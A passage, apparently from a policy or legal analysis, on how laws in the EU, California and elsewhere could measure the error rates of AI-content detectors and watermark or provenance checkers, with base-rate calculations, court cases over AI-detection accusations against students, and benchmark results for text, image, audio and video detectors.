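| AI-made: missed | 100 | 20 |
| AI-made: inconclusive | 0 | 250 |
| Other: correctly not flagged | 950 | 745 |
| Other: wrongly flagged | 50 | 5 |
| Other: inconclusive | 0 | 250 |
| Miss rate among answered cases | 10% | 2.7% |
| False positive rate among answered cases | 5% | 0.7% |

The detector fails both assumed limits in the first column and meets both in the second, although it now identifies 730 AI-made items instead of 900. Dividing the errors by all 1,000 items of each kind would lower the error rates further, to 2% and 0.5%, because this method counts every declined case as a correct answer.

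To prevent this, a rule has to require providers to report the share of inconclusive results separately for AI-made and other content, and it has to state how those results count. If the duty is to make content detectable, an inconclusive result on AI-made content should count as a miss, which puts this tool's miss rate at 27%. For other content, it depends on what happens next. If a university treats "inconclusive" like a negative, the student loses nothing. If it opens an inquiry, the student is in much the same position as after a false flag, so the relevant rate is 25.5%. The rule must also cover files that a tool rejects as too short or in an unsupported format. Otherwise a provider could lower its reported error rates by rejecting hard cases.

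This problem is especially serious for provenance tools, because many of them never give a negative answer. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company's checker draws no definitive conclusion when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark. If "no signal found" counts as inconclusive and the rule excludes inconclusive results, the checker's miss rate is zero no matter how much AI-generated content it fails to identify.

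OpenAI tested its text watermark at a 1% false positive rate, before strengthening it for languages where detection was weaker. The decoder found the mark in 69.0% of Spanish texts and 42.2% of Romanian ones. The Romanian miss rate is therefore 57.8% if "no signal found" counts as a miss, and zero otherwise. A rule on detection needs to count that result as a miss whenever the provider's own system made the content.

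### When signed metadata is wrong

OpenAI wrote in its 2024 post that metadata for text would have "no false positives" because it is cryptographically signed. This is a fair description of the signature check, which in practice does not accept a forged signature by chance. But users want to know about the content itself, and a correct check can still lead them to a false conclusion about it.

| What happened | What the check returns | What a user may wrongly conclude |
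|---|---|---|
| Someone photographs a screen showing an AI-generated image with a camera that signs its files | A trusted record from a camera | The scene was real |
| A platform removes the record from an AI-generated image | No record | No AI was involved |
| Someone signs a genuine photo with a key taken from an AI company | A trusted record from the AI company | AI made the photo |
| Someone signs a genuine photo as AI-made with a home-made certificate | A valid record from an untrusted signer | AI made the photo, if the tool reports the record without a warning |

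This table would contain no errors under a rule that assessed only the signature check. Under a rule that assessed whether the tool correctly identifies the provider's own output, the second row would be a miss and the third a false positive. The first row would also be a miss if the provider's system had made the image on the screen. The Code lists filming a screen among the ordinary alterations that detection should survive, so the provider could not dismiss this case as unusual.

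The fourth row depends on how the tool treats untrusted signers. If it reports their records as positives, anyone can create false positives with free software. If it ignores them, it will miss AI-generated content from small companies whose certificates do not lead back to a trusted source. Either choice lowers one error rate by raising the other, even though signed metadata has no decision threshold.

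Wrongly issued records may also become more common as models run on people's own computers. The Code requires signatories to keep their signing keys confidential unless the deployment makes secure handling impossible, as when the model runs locally. A user who extracts the key from such a model could sign any photograph as the model's output.

A record can be missing for several reasons, and the law treats them differently. OpenAI's help page lists content that predates its marking, content from an unsupported product, and files that lost their metadata during upload or editing. Older content may fall outside the duty to mark. Unmarked content from an unsupported product is a failure to mark if the duty covers that product, and lost metadata is a failure of robustness. Since the tool gives the same answer in every case, a tester can tell them apart only by using files whose history is known.

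California's rule for platforms avoids most of these questions by measuring accuracy against the provenance record. The platform's interface must "reliably" indicate whether that record identifies the content as AI-generated or as captured by a camera, so a platform that accurately displays a false record complies.

### Thirty decoders and one photograph

Under the Code, each provider is responsible for its own system, so a person who wants to know whether any AI made a photograph has to check with all of them. A 2026 overview by the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight describes separate checkers from Google and OpenAI, and other providers need detection tools too. A single service that runs every decoder is the sensible response, but the decoders' errors add up.

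If 30 providers' decoders each have a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, the chance that a genuine photograph passes all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 0.74. The chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

If a service checks images with 30 providers' decoders, each with a false positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flags about one genuine photograph in four, even though every decoder meets the assumed limit. Dependence between the decoders could lower this combined rate, which could never exceed 30%, the sum of the individual rates. If each decoder's false positive rate were 0.01%, the combined rate would be about 0.3%. The combined rate also rises with the number of providers. With 100 providers, it would be 63% if each decoder's rate were 1%, and 1% if each were 0.01%.

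Keeping the combined false positive rate of 30 decoders at 1% would limit each to about 0.03%, which would lower detection. The red/green decoder for 100-word passages meets a 1% limit on its own with a decision threshold of 63 green words. As one of 30 such decoders, it would need a threshold of 68, which gives a false positive rate of 0.02% for that decoder and 0.6% for all 30 combined. Its detection rate would fall from about 95% to 71%.

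The Code does not address this trade-off. It commits signatories to make their detection tools work together by 2 February 2027, in one or more of these ways:

- They can support a standard access method that routes a query to the relevant decoders.
- They can embed a publicly readable signpost in the content, which tells a checker which decoder to use.
- They can join a shared detection service.
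- They can adopt another solution that achieves comparable interoperability.

The choice affects accuracy as well as convenience. A signpost can cut the number of decoders that run on a file from 30 to one or two, which removes most of the problem as long as the signpost survives and nobody forges it. A service that queries every provider still has the full problem. The Code's reliability measure applies to each signatory's own techniques taken together, so no provider is responsible for the combined rate across providers, and the operator of a shared service cannot lower that rate without controlling the decoders' thresholds.

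A rule on interoperable detection needs to limit the combined false-positive rate and give someone the power to divide that limit among the decoders. It also needs to specify which providers must tighten their limits when another joins. Signed metadata adds little to the combined rate because its false positives come from misuse and do not accumulate by chance with each extra check.

### One missed file or a rate

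On a literal reading, Article 50(2) requires every output to be "detectable", so one missed file is a breach. A statistical decoder cannot meet that duty, because some watermarked passages will always score below the threshold. The second sentence of Article 50(2) supports a less strict reading, since it requires "technical solutions" to be reliable as far as technically feasible, and reliability is a property of a method over many files. The Code follows this second reading when it calls for low error rates, but it does not bind the courts.

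California's civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day that a provider is in violation counts as a separate one. A provider whose verification tool does not work for 30 days would therefore be liable for $150,000. The penalty for failing to mark content is less clear, because the act requires a hidden disclosure in "any" image, video or audio content that the system creates or alters beyond a minor modification. Suppose a system produces 100,000 images a day and a software fault leaves 0.1% of them unmarked for 30 days. If each day of non-compliance is one violation, the penalty is again $150,000. If each of the 100 unmarked images a day is a violation, the penalty is $15 million.

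The text does not clearly rule out counting violations by day or by image. A provider could argue that the daily clause shows how the legislature meant violations to be counted. A prosecutor could answer that the clause covers continuing failures, and that each unmarked image is a complete violation on the day the system releases it. The words "to the extent it is technically feasible" protect a provider whose method cannot mark a certain kind of file, but they offer less protection when a method that normally works fails.

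The per-item reading suits marking better than detection. A provider can run its encoder on every file and check the result before release. It cannot control what happens to the file afterwards, and its decoder will make some errors even on unaltered content. A rule for detection therefore needs to set a maximum miss rate on a defined set of files.

False positives need a separate error rate because a duty to make "outputs" detectable does not cover them. A genuine photograph is not an AI output, so a provider whose tool flagged every photograph as AI-generated would still satisfy that wording. In the EU, only the reliability requirement would rule out such a tool. In California, a prosecutor would have to argue that the tool does not let users "assess" content.

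## Base rates and the share of flags that are wrong

Even if a law limited false positives and misses separately, a flagged student or photographer would not know how likely the flag is to be right. That probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on the base rate as well as on the tool's two error rates.

### One tool at three base rates

Call the detection rate d, the false positive rate f and the base rate b. In a large batch, the AI-made items that the tool flags are a share d × b of everything it checks, and the wrongly flagged items are a share f × (1 − b). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

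PPV = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a tool detects 95% of AI-made items, wrongly flags 1% of the others, and checks 100,000 items.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99.0% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 83.3% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

The tool is the same in every row. In the last row, only 100 items are AI-made, and each of the other 99,900 has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged.

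The same result can be stated more briefly in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by d ÷ f, called the likelihood ratio, which is 95 for this tool. At a 50% base rate the odds rise from 1:1 to 95:1, and at 0.1% they rise from 1:999 to about 1:10. A vendor can vouch for the tool's likelihood ratio but not for the starting odds, which depend on where the tool is used.

Ignoring the starting odds is called the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work by Bar-Hillel from 1980. The mistake is easy to make with a good tool. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a text detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI essays and 95% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-generated, only about 16% of its flags are right.

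*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that look for AI-invented references in research papers, found that if 2% of references were invented, only 4% of the flags raised by GPT-5.1 would be correct. The base rate does not change which tool is best, because that depends on the likelihood ratio. A benchmark can therefore rank tools correctly without showing that any of them is good enough to use.

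### The false positive rate that a target requires

Turning the formula round gives the false positive rate needed for a chosen share of correct flags, p:

f = d × b × (1 − p) ÷ (p × (1 − b))

If 1% of items are AI-generated and a detector catches 90% of them, 95% of its flags will be correct only if its false positive rate is no higher than about 0.05%, or one wrong flag in roughly 2,100 human-made items. The 1% false positive rate that researchers commonly use for text is about twenty times too high. Better detection hardly helps, since even a detector that caught every AI-generated item would need a false positive rate no higher than 0.053%.

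Another way to reduce the share of wrong flags is to require a second piece of evidence whose errors are independent of the first. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested whether two detectors' errors were independent, using 1.77 million English pages where every flag was a false positive. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, compared with 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. If two tools like the one in the table had fully independent errors, both would flag 90% of AI-made items and 0.01% of others. At a 0.1% base rate, about 90% of the items flagged by both would be AI-made, compared with 9% of the items flagged by one tool alone.

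Detectors' errors can be correlated for the people most at risk of being wrongly flagged. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. If the errors had been independent, the seven detectors would all have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most, but they did so in 18. Those detectors are old and current ones may behave differently, but a writing style that sets off one tool may well set off another. Two products from one company are a particularly weak combination. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* left a third detector out of its estimates because its misses overlapped heavily with those of another tool by the same developer.

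### What "not flagged" is worth

As AI content becomes common, the risk shifts to the items that the tool does not flag. The share of those that are AI-made is

(1 − d) × b ÷ ((1 − d) × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b))

Suppose a tool catches 60% of AI-made images and wrongly flags 1% of other images. At a 5% base rate, about 2% of the images it doesn't flag are AI-made. That share rises to 29% at a 50% base rate and 78% at a 90% base rate. Flags become more reliable as the base rate rises, and at a 50% base rate 98% of them are correct.

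An editor who treated "not flagged" as "genuine" would then be wrong about nearly three in ten unflagged images. Raising the detection rate to 95% would cut the share of AI-made images among the unflagged ones from 29% to about 5%. A law that limited only false positives would not reduce this risk, which grows as AI-made images become more common, even if the tool stays the same.

### From the cost of errors to a decision threshold

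Suppose the available evidence puts the probability that an item is AI-made at q. Flagging it risks a wrong flag, with an average cost of (1 − q) × the cost of a wrong flag. Leaving it alone risks a miss, with an average cost of q × the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

q > cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

If wrongly flagging human work is as bad as missing AI-made work, the operator should flag anything more likely than not to be AI-made. If a wrong flag is 50 times as bad as a miss, the operator should flag only items with a probability above 98% of being AI-made.

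The table below shows how this affects the threshold for the red/green decoder on 100-word passages, with the same assumptions as before and 10% of the passages watermarked. The cost ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them.

| Use | Cost of a wrong flag, in misses | Probability needed | Green words needed | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform label | 1 | 50% | 63 | 0.6% | 95% |
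| Accusation against a student | 50 | 98% | 68 | 0.02% | 71% |
| Evidence for a criminal conviction | 1,000 | 99.9% | 72 | 0.0006% | 38% |

The decoder needs a different threshold for each of the three uses, so a statute that fixed one false positive rate for all of them would be too strict for labels or too loose for trials. The threshold also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of passages were watermarked, a label would require 66 green words instead of 63.

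The table also doesn't show that borderline flags are less reliable than the average flag. At the label setting, about 95% of all flags are right, but a passage with exactly 63 green words, which barely crosses the threshold, has only a 52% chance of being watermarked. Someone with such a passage should not be judged by the 95% figure.

### A platform label

A platform can remove a wrong label, so each error does little harm and a low threshold makes sense. But at high volume, the errors can still be numerous. If a platform checked 10 million uploads a day and 5% were AI-made, the tool with 95% detection and 1% false positives would wrongly label 95,000 genuine uploads every day.

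The wording of a label affects how much harm an error does. China's "suspected" grade does less damage to a wrongly flagged photographer than India's statement that the content is synthetic, and so supports a lower threshold. Correct labels may also do harm. In a post collected on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, Mike Masnick argues that the EU's marking rules will burden people who use AI properly the most. If correct flags do harm legitimate users, the threshold should be higher than the formula above gives.

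### An accusation against a student

For a student, which essays the teacher checks matters as much as which detector the teacher uses. The base rate is that of the whole class if the teacher runs every essay through the detector, and higher if the teacher checks only essays that already look suspicious. But the higher base rate helps less than it seems to if the same polished, predictable prose raised both the teacher's suspicion and the detector's score.

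The best-known court ruling on such an accusation concerns Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York State. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Newby's professor ran a paper on Christianity and Islam through Turnitin, whose detector flagged it as wholly AI-generated. Newby denied this and appealed within the university. According to Newsday, Adelphi told the court that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and that the professor had also weighed the essay's content. On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber held that the finding was "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to expunge Newby's record, according to the Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026).

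The law firm Steptoe gives Newby's score as 100%. Schnell points out that such a percentage can be an estimate of how much of the text looks AI-written, or a rescaled model score. It does not necessarily mean that AI certainly wrote the essay, which would require that no person could have written it.

Newby sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging decisions by bodies such as universities, so the judge did not have to decide how often Turnitin is wrong. Courts have typically not had to decide this. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a commercial site's list, counts one clear student win, two wins for schools and three pending US cases as of mid-2026. Every decision was based on process, such as whether the student had a fair hearing, and no court had found a detector itself unlawful. In one case that a student lost, against the University of Minnesota, the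 evidence combined results from the detector GPTZero with faculty judgment.

Other disputes have gone both ways:

- The Supreme Court of Tatarstan, in Russia, confirmed that a university had unlawfully expelled a linguistics student over suspected AI use in a thesis, according to RAPSI's *Суд признал незаконным отчисление студентки из-за подозрений в использовании ИИ* (2026).
- A senior at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F through an internal appeal, as reported by Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*.
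- A Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal, citing fabricated references in the thesis, according to Ali (2026), in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*.

The Dubai evidence is better than a detector score. Honest writers rarely cite works that do not exist, so a fabricated reference has a high likelihood ratio, and anyone can check it by looking the work up. The check has to be done by hand, because the automated tools in *HALLMARK* would be wrong too often.

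### Evidence in court

US federal courts have no special rule for detector output. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but it does not clearly apply when a party presents a program's result without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. The version published for comment in 2025, which UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces, would have applied the Rule 702 tests to "machine-generated evidence".

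In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules, reported a revised text. It covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system works. The accompanying note allows other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error".

The note does not specify which kind of error it means. A tool that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine exhibits arguably has a low rate of both kinds, yet more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong if one exhibit in a thousand were fake. The note tells courts to consider whether the developer or others validated the process in circumstances similar to the case. A judge could use that to ask about the base rate, which the draft doesn't mention.

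The Committee also keeps a working draft of Rule 901(c), on deepfakes. A party who calls an exhibit an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the exhibit would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The first step helps by raising the base rate of fakes among the exhibits the court examines. If other evidence already makes it 20% likely that a recording is fake, a positive from the same tool raises that to 96%. With no other evidence and a base rate of one in a thousand, a positive raises the probability to only 9%, which should not be enough to support a finding of fabrication. The draft does not settle whether a detector's result alone can satisfy the first step.

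A risk score for defendants shows how a modestly accurate tool can fall short of the "more likely than not" standard. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) put the likelihood ratio of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, at 4.3 for violent crime. In the paper's Florida data, where the base rate was 17.3%, 47% of the people COMPAS flagged went on to reoffend violently. At a 2% base rate, the projected share is 8%.

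Neither draft rule is close to adoption. The Committee deferred both to its autumn meeting for discussion with technology experts, and in June its parent body sent Rule 707 back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version is more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

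The Committee's main reason for waiting to act on deepfakes was that courts have seen few of them. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge. That figure leaves out any fake that nobody noticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal indictment in Texas that rested on fabricated recordings from an informant. Nobody has shown that AI made the recordings, and nothing public suggests that a forensic examination exposed them.

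If courts exclude detectors, judges and jurors must identify synthetic media themselves, and they also make errors. The evidence rules assume that people can tell real from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier examine this assumption in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). But a detector's false positive can harm a party with genuine evidence. Lee (2026) notes in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. A false positive on that footage would have supported those claims.

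When prosecutors must prove that content is AI-made, the standard is higher still. In September 2026, a New Hampshire jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in the state's first deepfake prosecution. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) links the verdict to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-made, though juries do not give reasons.

### Passenger data and case C-817/19

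Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, national authorities run air passengers' booking data through automated checks for links to terrorism and serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, acknowledged that officials who reviewed the automated matches found a large share of them to be wrong.

When real targets are rare, most matches will almost inevitably be wrong. If one passenger in 100,000 is a real target, a system that finds every target and wrongly matches only 0.1% of other passengers will still produce about 100 wrong matches for each correct one.

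The judges left the Directive in force but read it narrowly, and they set no maximum share of false matches. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Court's press release, states that the powers must stay within what is strictly necessary, and that a member state may not extend the system to flights within the EU without a genuine terrorist threat. The judgment also requires a person to review each match individually before the authorities act on it. This reduces the harm from a false match if the reviewer has information the machine lacked. An officer can look into a passenger's travel and identity, but a university official who rereads an essay after seeing a high score has little new to go on.

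### Which quantity a law should limit

**The false positive rate** is the easiest measure to regulate. A laboratory can measure it on human work alone, a provider can control it, and a limit on it protects every honest person equally at any base rate. But a provider can meet that limit even when most of its customers' flags are wrong.

**The share of wrong flags** is closer to what a flagged person cares about, but using it as the only limit has a serious flaw, because honest students would have less protection as cheating became more common. Suppose a law required 95% of flags to be right, and the tool detected 95% of AI-made essays. At a 1% base rate, the tool could wrongly flag only 0.05% of honest essays. At 50% it could wrongly flag 5%, and at 90% it could wrongly flag 45%. In that last case, out of 1,000 essays, the tool could correctly flag 855 and wrongly flag 45 of the 100 honest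 ones, and still comply with the law.

**The number of people harmed** depends on scale. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the expected number of innocent people flagged as the number checked times the false positive rate. A service that checks a billion genuine items a day with a false positive rate of 0.01% wrongly flags 100,000 of them. A fixed cap on that number would be hard for large services to meet and have no effect on small ones, although a wrong flag can harm a student at a small school just as badly. The number is more useful for deciding how many staff a platform needs to hear appeals, or when it must report to a regulator.

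The first two limits are compatible if different parties are responsible for them. Providers can keep the false positive rate low wherever customers use the tool. The institution that acts on the flags chooses whom to check and what happens next, so it can be responsible for the share of flags that are wrong.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The obvious objection to the second limit is that nobody knows the base rate, which also changes as people adopt AI or learn to avoid detectors. Published figures may also measure the wrong thing. *HALLMARK* cites a figure of 53 out of 4,841 papers at the NeurIPS 2025 conference with invented references, but the base rate for a tool that checks individual references is the share of references that are invented, which is much lower.

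An institution can, however, calculate the maximum share of flags that are wrong without knowing the base rate. Wrong flags make up at most a share f of all items, where f is the tool's false positive rate. If the tool flags a share r of all items, at most f ÷ r of its flags are wrong. For example, if a university's tool has a false positive rate of 0.5% and flags 4% of essays, at most one flag in eight is wrong. If it flags only 0.6% of essays, up to 83% of the flags could be wrong, and the university should stop making accusations based on those flags. This maximum changes as AI use rises or falls, because r changes too.

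The weak point is f, the false positive rate, which the institution has to measure on its own kind of text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured it on applications written before the release of ChatGPT, so every flag was wrong. The rate was very low on the strictest setting, but rose tenfold for one detector when the researchers also counted "mixed" results and lowered the confidence required. They could not measure how often the detectors missed AI-written text, but the limit f ÷ r does not depend on that. Old essays are an imperfect guide if students' own style has since changed.

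Anyone who knows a tool's detection rate (d) and false positive rate (f) can estimate the base rate from the share of items it flags (r) as (r − f) ÷ (d − f). If the tool with 95% detection and 1% false positives flagged 6% of items, the estimated base rate would be about 5.3%. The estimate is unreliable when AI content is rare. If the tool flagged 1.2% of items, the formula would give 0.2%, but a true false positive rate of 1.2% instead of 1% would mean there was no AI content.

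A judge with a single recording can't use this approach, because there is no batch from which to calculate a flag rate. An expert can instead give the likelihood ratio for recordings of that kind and the resulting probability for several starting probabilities, such as 1%, 10% and 50%. The judge then has to choose a starting probability based on the other evidence in the case.

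## Error rates of current tools on unaltered content

The calculations above need measured detection and false positive rates. On English prose, the best commercial detectors now wrongly flag well under 0.1% of human texts and catch nearly everything that a chatbot writes from a plain request. Detectors for images, audio and video make far more errors on material from social media, and many free text detectors are unusable at their default settings. Designers can calculate a watermark decoder's false positive rate in advance, although real text can break the assumptions behind the calculation.

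### Text detectors under a cap on false positives

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) with RoBERTa, an older free detector trained on GPT-2 output. The test used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, and a matching set written by each of four AI models from 2025.

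The two economists set a cap on the false positive rate, adjusted each detector's decision threshold to stay within it, and counted the misses. The ranges below run from the easiest AI model to detect to the hardest.

| Detector | AI text missed at a 0.5% cap | AI text missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
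| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human passages at every decision threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that its scores cluster at the two ends of the scale. It therefore met a 1% cap on false positives at all of these thresholds, but could meet a 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing. The choice between these limits determines whether this version of the tool is useful, though a legislature might regard them as similar.

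These results make the detectors look slightly more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds using the same passages they then scored. Errors were more common on short texts. With thresholds tuned to each genre, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, and none of the résumés, which averaged 790. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews and none of the résumés.

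### Newer generators

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested the same three commercial products on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words and on new text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote some passages from a short request, such as one for a story about a lost dog. For others, it received five passages by a real author and wrote a new one in the same style.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Missed, short request | Missed, imitating an author |
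|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Nobody edited the imitations after the model wrote them, so the last column covers unaltered text. Giving the model a few samples of someone's writing to imitate can raise the miss rate from almost nothing to 10% or more. Miss rates were highest for scientific writing, at 24–29%. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were on fiction, where its false positive rate was 10%.

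GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the 495 human-written passages in Epoch AI's test, which may reflect a better version of the tool or easier passages. If its false positive rate were still 0.71%, the chance of that result would be only about 3%, assuming the passages were independent. But Epoch AI used no short reviews, the genre on which GPTZero had previously done worst.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, found that general-purpose chatbots can now do the same job as dedicated detectors. The models received a single document and fixed instructions, with no web access or tools. On 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest Pangram each identified 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Among 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human-written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini 4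 Carbon flagged one.

One of the researchers works at Pangram, but the counts are large enough to be informative. Zero false positives in 9,687 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, and one is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.05%. The previous section estimated that the false positive rate must be roughly 0.05% or lower for 95% of flags to be correct when one text in a hundred is AI-made. Both tools meet that requirement on texts like these.

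The models' training data might have included the public benchmarks, so Desai and colleagues also used 200 stories from after the detectors' training cutoffs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Models have only recently become this accurate. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, still wrongly flagged about 14% of the fully human texts.

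The detectors are weakest on human writing that an AI system has reworked. On the 860-document sample, the leading chatbots missed 19–23% of such texts. The benchmarks count any text a model has processed as AI-written, even if the edit changed only 2% of the words.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) used AI to lightly edit research abstracts from 2013–2015, within the limits that academic guidelines allow, and counted flags on the results as false positives. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. The previous study instead counted an error when a detector failed to flag a lightly edited text. Regulators can't make much use of either study's error rates until the law defines "altered".

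The same paper found that detectors flagged 9–15% of unedited abstracts from 2023–2025, whereas vendors claim less than 1%. Some of those researchers probably did use AI, so some of the flags may be correct.

### From the benchmark to the web

A detector that stays within a false-positive limit on benchmark text can exceed it on other text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used a free version of Pangram with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human benchmark text. On web pages saved before 2022, when AI text was rare, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused them.

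Its detection rate also depended on the test set. It caught 90% of fully AI-generated English text when the tests included data closely related to its training examples, and 73% when they did not.

The commercial version did much better, flagging 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period. But it caught only 71% of AI-generated text in languages other than English, and the free version caught 36%. The test used text from 2023 models, so current rates may differ. Meeting an error limit in English is weak evidence that a company's tool would meet it for users who write in Romanian or Chinese.

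Free AI detectors vary enormously in accuracy. The table compares false positive rates from two sources. The first column gives rates from *Who Writes What* (2025) on the human texts in RAID, a 2024 benchmark, at a threshold of 0.5. The second gives rates from *Style as a Confound* (2026), in which Park, Jeong and Kim ran detectors, as downloaded, on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before 2023.

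| Free detector | Human texts in RAID | Non-native manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 23.2% | 25.2% |
| RADAR | 3.5% | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2 detector) | 2.9–6.6% | 93.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The high error rates are partly due to the tools' settings. GLTR's rate on RAID falls to 0.05% at a threshold of 0.95. The jumps for RADAR and RoBERTa are harder to explain. The manuscripts differ from RAID's texts, and the two teams may also have installed or configured the tools differently. Either way, a school can infer little about its own copy of a free detector from a published error rate.

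Commercial tools vary less, but not all of them are good. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that, in a test by the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, some detectors recognised every human text and others recognised none. RAID still separates old tools from new ones, but it is becoming too easy for the best. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts from RAID and caught every text that newer models wrote for the study.

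### Images, audio and video

Published results for other media are worse, and the most detailed are older. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,975 images, 56.5 hours of audio and 45 hours of video that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Much of this material came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists. The team traced original sources where they could, labelled each item real or fake, and ran free and commercial detectors on the collection.

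The AUC columns, where 0.5 means guessing, are for the free detector that did best on this collection.

| Medium | AUC on the detector's original test data | AUC on the 2024 collection | Best commercial tool: detection rate | Best commercial tool: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 77% | about 21% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 84% | about 7% |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 71% or 79% | about 1% or 4% |

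The last column is calculated from the precision and detection rates in the paper and the numbers of real and fake items. Images have two values because no one tool is best on every measure. If one video in a hundred were fake, fewer than 4% of the best video tool's flags would be correct. At the same rate of fakes, about 40% of flags from the image tool with the lowest false positive rate would be correct, but it would miss 29% of the fakes.

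Part of the drop comes from new generators. Two of the free video detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the type behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. After the team retrained them on part of the collection, which included such videos, the gap shrank to about 5%. The best free video detector's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 detector also missed most images from other models, because it was built to detect only DALL-E 3 images.

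Several features of the collection make the tools look either worse or better than they would in ordinary use:

- People submitted items that they found hard to judge, so the collection contains few easy cases.
- Most items had already passed through social media, which usually compresses files. The results therefore measure robustness as well as reliability on untouched content.
- Where the team could not trace a recording, it labelled the audio fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed and there was some other sign of fakery. This favours the commercial tools in the audio row.
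- When a detector failed to process a file, the team left that file out of its score.

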